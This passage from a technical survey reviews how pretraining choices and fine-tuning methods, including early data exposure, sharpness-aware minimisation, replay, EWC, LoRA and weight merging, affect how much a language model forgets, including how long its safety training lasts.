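The source of the training signal may also matter. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.7-billion-weight model late safety training in which it wrote its own answers and a teacher model supplied target probabilities for each token. The teacher had seen safety data throughout its pretraining. After later fine-tuning, the share of harmful requests that the student answered rose by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a model that had received only ordinary safety post-training. The student had more safety training in total, so the comparison isn't even. But Shang and colleagues report that the benefit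 required both the safety-pretrained teacher and the student's own answers, which extra data alone wouldn't explain.

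## Training choices made earlier that make behaviour last

Two models can score equally well on a task and still lose it at different rates when fine-tuned on something else. Suppose a linear model has two inputs, one that appears in all text and one that appears only in text about music. Models with coefficients (4, 0) and (1, 3) both fit a music example with input (1, 1) and target 4. Fine-tuning them on a chemistry example with input (1, 0) and target 1 changes the first model's coefficients to (1, 0), so its output for the music example falls from 4 to 1. The second model already fits the chemistry example, so its coefficients don't change and its output for the music example stays at 4.

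Testing the two models on music before fine-tuning would have shown no difference between them. Which one a developer ends up with depends on how the model first learned about music.

### Early exposure to post-training data

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, studied this in language models trained in three stages. They pretrained each model on C4, a collection of web text, post-trained it on a much smaller target dataset, and then fine-tuned it on a third dataset, as a later user might. The target was either MusicPile, a collection of music texts, or FLAN, a set of instructions with answers. The third dataset was either ChemPile, a collection of chemistry texts, or whichever of MusicPile and FLAN was not the target. Most models had 135 million weights and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens.

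In early exposure, the developer mixes some of the target data into pretraining. The mixing fraction $\lambda$ is the share of the target dataset that the model is trained on during pretraining, from 0 to one complete pass. Feng and colleagues then post-trained every model on the target data until its loss on held-out examples stopped falling, and measured this loss again after the last training stage.

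When music was the target and chemistry was the last training stage, $\lambda$ made almost no difference to the music loss right after post-training. But after the chemistry training, models with a higher $\lambda$ had a lower music loss. This held for music datasets of 30 million, 150 million and 300 million tokens. The benefit of early exposure therefore became visible only after further training.

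Models with a higher $\lambda$ had trained on the music data one extra time, so Feng and colleagues ran a second test with a fixed budget. Each model trained on the music data exactly once, with a fraction $\lambda$ in pretraining and the rest in post-training. Moving data into pretraining raised the loss right after post-training but lowered it after the chemistry stage. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes, which suits a developer who cares about both losses. They also report that the loss after the chemistry stage fell consistently as $\lambda$ rose, so a developer who cared only about retention might put nearly all the data in pretraining.

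Results from a single learning rate can be misleading, so they also varied the settings of both later stages and compared the best combinations of old and new performance. Early exposure improved these combinations in all four sequences of datasets. In models with 1 billion weights, it still helped them keep what they had learned about music but made no noticeable difference to how well they kept FLAN. It did help with Tülu 3, a newer instruction dataset that also covers code, mathematics and safety.

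Changes to post-training can add to the benefit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, helped both the small and the larger models keep the target data. Mixing a little web text into post-training, a form of replay, helped the small models but did little for the larger ones on this measure.

Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in a public model, OLMo 2 7B. They fine-tuned its SFT version on chemistry and measured the change in loss on 50,000 of its SFT examples. Among examples that the SFT model had predicted equally well, it forgot those that were already familiar to the base model about a quarter as much as the others. This evidence is weaker because they did not control the base model's pretraining data, and familiar examples may be easier to retain for other reasons.

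### Why early exposure protects a skill

Feng and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network. In the simplest case, each coefficient is the product of two weights, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other. If pretraining text never contains the music input, both weights for that input stay near zero, so they get almost no gradient in post-training. The network instead fits the music example by raising the shared coefficient, which gives (4, 0). Later chemistry training lowers that coefficient, and the network loses the music answer.

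If pretraining includes some music, the weights for the music input grow. The network can then reach (1, 3), which fits the music example without disturbing the shared coefficient. Chemistry text never uses the music input, so it produces no gradient for those weights.

A small share of music in the mixture can be enough. These networks learn strong features before weak ones. A feature's strength in the mixture is its strength in the target data multiplied by that data's share of the mixture. A feature of strength 20 in music text therefore has a strength of 0.4 if music makes up 2% of the mixture, and zero if there is no music. The theory is too strict for real networks, which can form some new features during post-training. It also assumes that the target data has directions that appear in no other text, which is more plausible for musical notation than for following instructions.

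### Repeating a small dataset throughout pretraining

Specialised pretraining repeats the target data tens of times during pretraining, whereas Feng and colleagues showed it to a model at most once. The method's developers trained a model with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, of which up to 5% came from a dataset of about 300 million tokens. At 5%, this amounts to about 33 passes through the dataset. They then fine-tuned the model on the same dataset until its loss on unseen examples stopped falling, and did the same with a model pretrained only on general text. The table shows how much including the dataset in pretraining improved results in each of three domains.

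| Domain | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Saving in pretraining tokens for equal loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The smaller model did better on proofs than a model three times its size that was trained on proofs only during fine-tuning. The models with early data also lost less of their general knowledge, since they started closer to the domain and needed less adjustment. Mixing general text into fine-tuning helped the models without early data but didn't close the gap.

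Most of the gain seems to come from less overfitting. When a model trained on domain data alone, its loss on unseen examples began to rise after roughly five passes. In pretraining, the surrounding web text makes memorisation harder. A model that had already trained on the music data 33 times overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model training on it for the first time. The many repetitions may explain why early data improved the immediate result here but not in Feng and colleagues' experiments. These experiments had no third stage of fine-tuning on something else, so they don't show whether the domain knowledge would survive it.

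Mixing domain data into pretraining beats fine-tuning alone when the domain is unlike the rest of the pretraining text and the dataset is large enough that pretraining doesn't repeat it too often. In a test on English-to-Japanese translation, the advantage grew from about 2% to 5% as the share of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining fell from 10% to 0.1%. With datasets of 30 million tokens or fewer, long pretraining repeated the data so often that the advantage shrank or reversed. Adding the data only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better for the 30-million-token dataset, but a 3-million-token dataset still led to overfitting.

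The best share also falls as pretraining gets longer, from 10% for runs under 30 billion tokens to 2% for runs beyond about 240 billion. Pretraining a model specially is also expensive when a good public one exists. The developers estimate that their smaller model, which is cheaper to run, would recoup its extra training cost only after processing about a trillion tokens.

### Safety data in pretraining

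In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used pretraining data to teach a model safe behaviour. They scored web text for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite harmful passages with context about their dangers, which produced about 100 billion tokens. They turned the most harmful passages into short moral lessons and into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. They also inserted a special tag at random points in harmful text, so that the model learned to predict the tag in such text.

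While the model writes, a search method called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly drops those after which the model gives the tag a high probability. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, these measures cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. Maini and colleagues report that when the tag was taught only in fine-tuning, the association failed after further harmless fine-tuning.

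Sam and colleagues tested when in pretraining to introduce the same kinds of safety data. Before that point, their models read only text that the filter had rated safe. Under ordinary sampling, both the base and instruction-tuned models were safest when the safety data began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the very beginning worked best at all three stages. But when an automated search looked for strings of characters that would make a model comply, models with SafeBeam resisted better if the safety data had begun at 20% or 60%.

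Starting earliest gives a model the most safety data but isn't always best, so the amount of data can't explain the whole pattern. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn refusals more deeply once it has a general grasp of language, whereas it needs long practice with the tag before the tag's probability is a reliable warning. They haven't tested either explanation directly.

### Flat and sharp minima

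Developers can also make a model's abilities more durable without adding any data about them. Near a minimum of the pretraining loss, moving a weight by $\Delta$ raises the loss by about

$$\frac{1}{2}\kappa\Delta^2$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature. If fine-tuning moves the weight by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.005 at a flat minimum with a curvature of 1, and by 0.5 at a sharp one with a curvature of 100. The two minima can be equally deep, in which case the models score the same until fine-tuning begins. With many weights, the curvature that matters is the one along the direction in which fine-tuning moves them.

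Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\varepsilon\|\leq\rho} L(w+\varepsilon)$$

Suppose a sharp minimum has a loss of 2.0 and a flat one has a loss of 2.1. Ordinary training would favour the sharp one because its loss is lower. Within a radius of $\rho=0.1$, however, the highest loss is 2.5 around the sharp minimum and 2.105 around the flat one, so SAM favours the flat one. At each step, SAM moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The extra gradient computation roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

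In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) used either AdamW or sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to pretrain models with 20 million to 150 million weights, then fine-tuned them on code, mathematics, music and general instructions. They compared models that had learned the new data equally well. The largest reported gain from SAM was for a model with 60 million weights, pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on code. Its loss on pretraining text rose by about 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 with AdamW, so the increase was 80% smaller with SAM. The gain was smallest for general instructions, which were probably closer to the pretraining text.

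SAM gave a similar or slightly worse loss before fine-tuning, but it still reduced forgetting when Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss. This suggests that it did not work simply by slowing pretraining down. The measured curvature along the direction of fine-tuning was also lower after SAM.

Much of the benefit remained when SAM was used only in the last 10% of pretraining, which makes it practical for larger models. Two copies of OLMo-2-1B, a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, were midtrained for 50 billion tokens each, one with SAM and one with AdamW. Before fine-tuning, the SAM copy averaged 42.9 on ten benchmarks and the AdamW copy 43.2. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, the SAM copy's average had fallen 31% less than the AdamW copy's. It fell 22% less after fine-tuning on another mathematics set and 35% less after Tülu 3, but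 SAM didn't reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on music.

It also helped when the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits to save memory, which involves no new data. The average score fell 40% less, measured from the AdamW copy's original score. About four fifths of the difference between the rounded models came from one mathematics benchmark, so the protection was less general than the average suggests. Watts and colleagues didn't test RL, and flat minima may matter less there if RL already changes less of what a model does.

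### When longer pretraining makes a model more fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a better base model can give a worse fine-tuned one, contrary to what developers usually expect. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, they call this catastrophic overtraining. They took checkpoints from OLMo-1B's pretraining and fine-tuned them on conversations, tuning the learning rate for each one. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did no better than a model with half as much pretraining.

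Springer and colleagues pretrained small models on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens and added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on pretraining text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also raised perplexity more in models pretrained for longer. Early in pretraining, more tokens still help because the base model improves faster than its sensitivity to these changes grows. Later, sensitivity can grow faster than the base model improves, so more tokens can make the final model worse.

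Their analysis of a two-layer linear network shows why. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but random noise in the weights then adds $c\sigma$, where $c$ depends on the amount of noise and the size of the network. If $c$ is 0.2, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1 and the noise adds back 0.2, while for a feature of strength 0.1 the amounts are 0.01 and 0.02. Because the network learns the strong features first, past a certain point each new feature adds more loss through noise than it removes.

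Overtraining isn't inevitable in practice. A longer-trained model may need only a small learning rate to learn the new task, and the smaller weight changes can offset its greater sensitivity. Springer and colleagues saw no overtraining in a model with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is far fewer tokens per weight than the smaller model was trained on, so the effect might still appear with longer pretraining.

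### Learning-rate decay as a possible cause

Rofin and colleagues attribute the growing sensitivity to the way developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. Each step of gradient descent multiplies a weight's distance to the minimum by $1-\alpha\kappa$, so if the curvature $\kappa$ is greater than $2/\alpha$, the weight overshoots and moves further from the minimum with each step. A learning rate of 0.01 rules out curvatures above 200, while a rate of 0.001 allows up to 2,000. Networks tend to drift towards regions of higher curvature until they reach this limit, so lowering the rate lets them settle where the curvature is higher. The exact limit applies to plain gradient descent, but language models may follow a similar pattern.

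Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness in public checkpoints by adding noise to the weights and measuring the KL divergence between the predictions of the noisy and original models. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, were trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, and the rate was lowered only near the end. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point, and fine-tuning also began to change the model's internal features more. If the number of tokens alone were responsible, sharpness should have risen during the constant phase too.

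They acknowledge that the timing doesn't prove causation, since they didn't repeat the pretraining with a different schedule. Watts and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their small models. They used 192 billion tokens in every run and found that shortening the final learning-rate decay reduced forgetting. The shortest decay they tried, 5% of training, gave the best balance of learning and forgetting, although 20% gave the best base model. Higher peak learning rates also helped, even when they made the base model worse.

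Learning rate decay is probably only part of the explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and those pretrained for longer were still more sensitive. This may be because a longer run has more steps at low learning rates in which to reach a sharp region, but the amount of pretraining could also matter independently.

### Stronger priors and fragile weights

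More pretraining can give a model a stronger prior and also make its old abilities easier to damage. These effects are compatible because fine-tuning doesn't include the old loss. Let the old loss be $\frac{1}{2}\kappa w^2$, with its minimum at 0, and the new loss be $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, with its minimum at 1. A Bayesian calculation would use the old loss as the prior and minimise the sum, which puts the weight at $1/(1+\kappa)$. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the new loss and, given enough time, moves the weight to 1.

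| Curvature of the old loss | Weight, old loss included | Rise in old loss | Weight, new loss only | Rise in old loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1 | 50 |

High curvature protects the old solution when the old loss is part of the objective, because the weight hardly moves. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves out the old loss, so the weight is free to move, and high curvature makes each movement more harmful. Real fine-tuning stops well before the old loss reaches 50, but the same movement still does 100 times as much damage as it would at low curvature.

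Longer pretraining can therefore strengthen a prior's influence on what a model learns next, because a new task has more features to reuse, but it can also make the model's answers on old material less stable. This greater sensitivity to further training might also explain why Ji and colleagues' models lost newly trained behaviour faster after longer pretraining, even if nothing pulled them back towards the pretrained state.

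## Retaining old behaviour during fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning leaves out the old loss, so developers who want to keep old behaviour have to put that loss back or find a substitute. They can mix in old text, penalise changes to the weights or to the model's outputs, let only some weights change, or average the old and new weights afterwards. These methods can all be combined with gentler optimiser settings, such as FINCH or a larger $\epsilon$ for the output layer. In practice, the methods differ mainly in whether they need the pretraining data, which the developers of most open models have not released.

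### Replay

Replay mixes earlier training data, or a substitute for it, into later training. If a share $p$ of the text is old, training minimises

$$(1-p)L_{\mathrm{new}}+p\,L_{\mathrm{old}}$$

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how large $p$ has to be. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, with 300,000 to 30 million tokens of each and 0% to 5% replay. They evaluated each of the 1,500 runs at the point where its loss on held-out new text was lowest. With 1% replay, the models forgot little of their pretraining text and learned the new text about as well as without replay.

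The loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning closely followed the formula

$$L_{\mathrm{old}}=L^0_{\mathrm{old}}+A\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}}+E$$

where $L^0_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of new tokens, $N$ is the number of weights, and the other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. Replay enters the formula as if it made the model larger. For mathematics problems, $B$ is 9,135, so 1% replay has the same effect on forgetting as multiplying the number of weights by 92. With 30 million tokens of mathematics, the formula gives the smallest model a rise in old loss of 1.82 without replay and 0.12 with it. For the largest model, the figures are 0.20 and 0.07. Wikipedia is much closer to the pretraining text, and there 1% replay only halves the part of the rise that depends on $p$.

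About 0.06 of each rise comes from the constant $E$, which replay doesn't remove. Bethune and colleagues attribute this constant to the learning rate. Pretraining ended at a very low rate, and further training at a higher one, even on pretraining text, undoes some of the benefit of that low rate.

The earlier one-weight example suggests why 1% replay can be enough. If the old loss is $\frac{1}{2}\kappa w^2$ and the new loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, training with 1% replay ends at $w=0.99/(0.99+0.01\kappa)$. When $\kappa$ is 10,000, the old loss rises by 0.48, compared with 5,000 without replay. When $\kappa$ is 1, it rises by 0.49, compared with 0.5. A small share of old text mostly prevents the changes that would raise the old loss most.

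Replay needs little pretraining text, but the text has to be varied. One run with 1% replay reached its best point after about 600,000 pretraining tokens. When Bethune and colleagues gave their smallest model only a few pretraining tokens and a large new dataset, the pretraining tokens repeated so often that the model overfitted to them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

Replay also mainly preserves what the replayed data covers. In *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on eight tasks in sequence. Replaying the earlier tasks throughout training raised Llama3-8B's final average across the tasks from 39.2 to 45.5. But its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the sequence, was 3.1% with replay and 2.9% without it. A model trained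 with LoRA scored 44.2%, so replay failed to preserve much of the ability that could have been kept.

### When replay improves the new task

Replaying pretraining text during fine-tuning can help a model learn the new data. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million weights on about 4 billion tokens in total, of which 4 million came from a target dataset of mathematics, code or instructions. They shortened pretraining to make room for the replay, so the models with replay had no extra training. These models still reached a lower loss on unseen target text. Matching that loss without replay would have taken 1.09 to 1.87 times as much target data, depending on the dataset.

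Replay helped most when pretraining contained none of the target data, and it did not help when pretraining already contained three quarters of it. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay limits overfitting to a small dataset and slightly reduces instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning.

Kotha and Liang also tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion weights, replaying public text in place of Llama's unreleased training data. Replay improved accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and up to 2% on questions in Basque. But if half of each run is replay, covering the same new data takes twice as many steps. They measured only the new tasks, so these gains are not evidence about retention.

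Substitute text does not always work so well. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) describes fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model on Brazilian clinical guidelines, with English web text as half of the training mixture. On the smaller of two training sets, replaying this text reduced the average drop in scores on other tests from 1.9 points to 1.4. The benefit was smaller on the larger set, and replay lowered accuracy on the guidelines in both cases.

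### Replay without old data

A language model can write its own replay text. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the start-of-document token, it produced text like its pretraining data, even though post-training had turned it into a chat assistant. The output included the beginnings of a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. Generating the text by asking the model questions would have required prompts that covered everything it knew.

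A developer can train on replay text with the ordinary next-token loss or with Marek and colleagues' KL penalty. Suppose the old model gave "trial" a probability of 60% and "study" 40%, then wrote "trial". The next-token loss raises the probability of "trial" at that position, while the KL penalty keeps the split at 60 to 40. Over many samples from the old model, the two have the same average gradient, but the KL penalty's gradient is less noisy.

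The choice of loss matters more when the model didn't generate the replayed text itself. In the experiment on chip-design code, Marek and colleagues also replayed the training data of OLMo 3, another developer's model. This worked as well as self-generated text with the KL penalty, but with the next-token loss it caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because the model was learning a second new dataset.

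Replay can also save time, because it let small models learn Spanish at a high learning rate without forgetting much English.

### Adaptive replay schedules

Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, store examples from earlier tasks and replay each one when the model is likely to be forgetting it. Their program gives every example a memory strength $m$, which starts at 1 and decays at each step:

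$$m\leftarrow m\,e^{-h},\qquad h=\frac{a+g\,\phi(\ell)}{S}$$

Here $a$ is the base decay rate, $\phi(\ell)$ increases with the model's loss on the example, $g$ sets how much that loss matters, and $S$ is the example's stability. Replaying an example resets $m$ to 1 and usually raises $S$, so the next decay is slower. The chance of replay is proportional to $m^{-\zeta}$. With $\zeta=1$, an example with strength $m=0.3$ is three times as likely to be replayed as one with $m=0.9$. The gaps between replays grow over time, as in spaced repetition for human learners.

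After fine-tuning on three tasks in sequence, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 52.1 on three tests without replay, 52.8 with replay at fixed intervals and 54.5 with replay on the adaptive schedule. The adaptive schedule had a similar advantage over fixed intervals in two other models and added only about 5% to training time.

It is less clear that the growing gaps are responsible, because Lu and colleagues report two contradictory comparisons of intervals. In one, growing gaps reduced forgetting from 4.8% to 2.4%, while in the other, forgetting was 4.5% with growing gaps and zero with fixed ones. The method also needs stored examples, so it suits a developer's own sequence of tasks better than unreleased pretraining data.

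### Penalties on weights

Before large language models, researchers often tried to prevent forgetting by penalising changes to the weights. L2-SP, from 2018, pulls every weight $w_i$ towards its starting value $w_i^0$ with equal strength:

$$L_{\mathrm{new}}(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(w_i-w_i^0)^2$$

Weight decay has a similar form but pulls towards zero. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from 2017, multiplies each pull by the weight's importance to the old task, $F_i$:

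$$L_{\mathrm{new}}(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_iF_i(w_i-w_i^0)^2,\qquad F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x,w)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

$F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information, the squared gradient of the log probability averaged over the old data. It is large if a small change to the weight would greatly alter the old predictions.

Suppose two weights start at 0 and have Fisher values of 10 and 0.1. A new example has both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 1, so any two weights that add to 1 fit it. A weak L2-SP penalty leads to weights of 0.5 and 0.5. This is the solution closest to the start, and plain gradient descent also finds it. A weak EWC penalty leads to about 0.01 and 0.99, because it barely penalizes changes to the second weight. If $\frac{1}{2}\sum_iF_iw_i^2$ approximates the old loss, that loss rises by 1.26 with L2-SP and 0.05 with EWC.

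EWC is less helpful when the new task needs the important weight to change. If the new loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w_1-1)^2+\frac{1}{2}(w_2-1)^2$ and $\lambda$ is 1, the first weight stops at 0.09 and the second at 0.91, so the penalty preserves the old task but limits learning of the new one.

*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) derives EWC from Bayes' rule. The old data give a probability distribution over weights, which becomes the prior for the new task. EWC approximates this prior with a Gaussian centred on the old weights. This gives fine-tuning an explicit prior, which a pretrained starting point alone does not provide. But the usual version of EWC treats each weight separately, so it can't represent cases where two weights matter only in combination.

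Calculating $F_i$ properly requires the old data. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) instead reuses the running average of squared gradients that Adam has already computed. In its tests of EWC, both this estimate and the true Fisher values worked significantly better than penalising changes to every weight equally.

### Weight penalties in language models

Results in language models are mixed, partly because the right penalty strength is hard to find. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model was trained on new facts, and its accuracy on facts it already knew peaked at about 93% and fell to 78% by the end of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) raised the final accuracy to 83% without reducing what the model learned. A much stronger penalty raised it to 87%, but the model then learned only 44% of the new facts instead of 95%.

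The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, mattered just as much in *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026). Loss on old knowledge rose by 0.27 with $\lambda$ up to 40 and by 0.094 at 40,000. At 4 million the forgetting disappeared, but the model learned slightly less. Wang and colleagues used only $\lambda = 0.5$, and EWC hardly helped. Llama3-8B scored 3.3% on GSM8K with it and 2.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. The scale of $\lambda$ depends on how a program computes the loss and the Fisher values, so the two papers' settings aren't directly comparable, but failure at one setting is poor evidence against EWC.

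Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) tested the plain pull towards the starting weights in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 395,000 mathematics problems, then tested common sense, general knowledge and programming. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average score on these tests by 5.9 points in Gemma and 11.0 in Llama. With the pull, the average fell by 1.7 and 2.8 points, and the models learned mathematics almost as well.

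In an image network, however, fine-tuning with the same kind of penalty still reduced accuracy on the original images from 79.0% to 44.8%, compared with 36.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The old penalties are still worth testing, but success on one model is weak evidence that they will work on another.

### Penalties on outputs

Two networks can have different weights and give the same answers, so developers may prefer to penalise changes to the answers themselves:

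$$L_{\mathrm{new}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,D\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the old model, $\pi$ is the current one, and $Q$ is the set of prompts on which the penalty compares them. This is knowledge distillation with the old model as the teacher. Learning without Forgetting, which Li and Hoiem introduced for image networks in 2016, uses the new task's inputs as $Q$, so it needs no old data.

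The linear model with weights (2, 0) shows why the choice of prompts matters. Fine-tuning on a new example should raise its output for the input (1, 1) from 2 to 4, while its output for (0, 1) should stay at 0. A penalty for changing the output on (0, 1) leads to the weights (4, 0), which satisfy both requirements. If the penalty is instead applied to (1, 1) and counts as much as the new loss, with squared error for both, the output for (1, 1) settles at 3 and the weights at (2.5, 0.5). That output has moved only halfway to its target, and the output for (0, 1) has still changed to 0.5.

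Wang and colleagues' results with Learning without Forgetting closely resemble this example. Llama3-8B's final average on the eight new tasks was 33.1, compared with 39.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and its GSM8K score barely improved. In Qwen3.5-9B, the penalty raised GSM8K from 11.1% to 28.7% but lowered the new-task average from 50.2 to 38.2.

Marek and colleagues' KL penalty worked much better, probably because it used text that resembled pretraining data and did not constrain learning on the new task. A penalty on general text may still fail to preserve a particular ability. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) found that methods for reducing general forgetting did not preserve a model's ability to follow instructions about how to translate. The KL penalty in RL is limited in a related way because it normally applies only to the current task's prompts.

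### Freezing and LoRA

Freezing the body of a network and training a separate output layer for each task gives the firmest guarantee of retaining old behaviour, because restoring the old output layer restores the old model exactly. When Sanyal and colleagues did this with an image network, it kept its full 79.0% accuracy on the original images. But it averaged only 76.5% on the new datasets, compared with 91.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, because the frozen features didn't suit the new images well enough.

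LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two small trainable matrices:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

If $W_0$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. With rank 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they have 65,536 trainable weights, or 0.4% as many as $W_0$. A developer who stores $BA$ separately can remove it and recover the old model.

While $BA$ is in use, though, it can change the answer to any prompt. The rank limits how many directions the change can have, but not how large it is or whether old inputs have components along those directions. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma2-9B with LoRA on the same eight tasks in three different orders, and its GSM8K scores afterwards were 73.1%, 56.9% and 3.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning left it below 6% every time, so LoRA often helped a great deal, but not reliably.

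To control which directions change, Wang and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each weight matrix into channels. Each channel responds to one direction in the layer's input and writes one direction to its output. They estimated how much the new task would benefit from training each channel, and how much that training would disturb the layer's output on general text. Their estimate of the disturbance is essentially the quantity that Liu and colleagues used to explain why matching the pretraining optimiser reduces forgetting.

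The method trains the strength of every channel but changes the directions of only the selected ones. With it, Gemma2-9B scored between 74.2% and 75.5% on GSM8K in all three orders. In a test on Llama3-8B, the number of trainable channels stayed fixed while the choice of channels varied. The score was 51.4% with the channels expected to disturb old outputs least, and 2.7% with those expected to disturb them most. The choice of directions to change evidently matters far more here than the number of weights changed. A third of the general text was Python code, which may have helped the models keep their programming skills.

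Other comparisons disagree even about whether LoRA helps. In both language models that Sanyal and colleagues tested, LoRA preserved more general ability than ordinary fine-tuning but scored about 3 points lower in mathematics. With BERT, an older language model, *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 0.6% forgetting with LoRA and about 16% with EWC, but the LoRA model had lower average accuracy because it had learned less.

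On the Brazilian guidelines, by contrast, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. With the smaller training set, its scores on other tests fell by an average of 6.0 points, compared with 1.9 for full fine-tuning, and instruction following declined most. One proposed explanation is that LoRA adds strong new directions nearly at right angles to those in the original matrix, and that these interfere with unrelated tasks. Marek and colleagues also found that LoRA learned less and forgot more in a model with 205 million weights, but they used the same low learning rate for every method, which may not have suited LoRA.

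### Averaging and merging

Interpolation needs no change to training at all. The developer fine-tunes normally, then combines the old and new weights:

$$w=\alpha w_{\mathrm{old}}+(1-\alpha)w_{\mathrm{new}}$$

In the one-weight example, fine-tuning moves the weight from 0 to 1. Moving it halfway back, to 0.5, removes three quarters of the rise in old loss and gives up only a quarter of the improvement in new loss. This favourable trade-off depends on both losses being bowl-shaped along the line between the two models.

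Sanyal and colleagues' results are close to that prediction. Averaging the old and new weights equally recovered about 87% of the lost general ability in both language models, and kept 74% of the gain in mathematics in Gemma and 76% in Llama. Test scores don't necessarily change as losses do, so the close match may be partly luck.

Harmon and colleagues had much less success in a paper published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They merged each of three models with 7 billion weights with the checkpoint it had started from, by interpolating between the two. Mixing in even a little of the earlier checkpoint made Qwen2.5-Coder worse and OpenThinker3 severely worse. The third model, OpenThinker, improved slightly overall but got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly before merging. They conclude that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting.

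They suggest that their pairs of models may have been too far apart in weight space. The line between distant models can pass through weights that work badly for both tasks. They also merged only two checkpoints at a time, whereas earlier successes often combined eight or more. *ORBIT* (2026) addresses the distance problem by merging during fine-tuning whenever the current model has moved too far from the original.

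*MergeBench* (2025) is more favourable to merging. It found that merged models kept more of the base model's knowledge, especially if the merge added only a small multiple of each fine-tuned model's changes. *CapTrack* (2026) found that when models learned legal tasks, moving them closer to the original reduced forgetting but also lost some of the new ability. These results are compatible with Harmon and colleagues' if merging works for models that are still close together. Trying several values of $\alpha$ takes little compute because it requires only testing, not further training.

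### Weighting the new examples

Sanyal and colleagues give more weight to new examples that the old model already predicts well. Before fine-tuning, they measure the old model's loss $\ell_i$ on each example and multiply that example's training loss by $e^{-\ell_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the median loss. An example with half the median loss gets a weight of 0.61, and one with twice the median gets 0.14. The model therefore learns mostly from examples it already predicts fairly well, which require smaller changes.

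The method gave the best average of old and new scores in both language models. The risk is that the hard examples may contain what the developer most wants to teach. In the image network, the method kept 76.1% accuracy on the original images but scored 5.5 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on the new images.

### Unwanted priors

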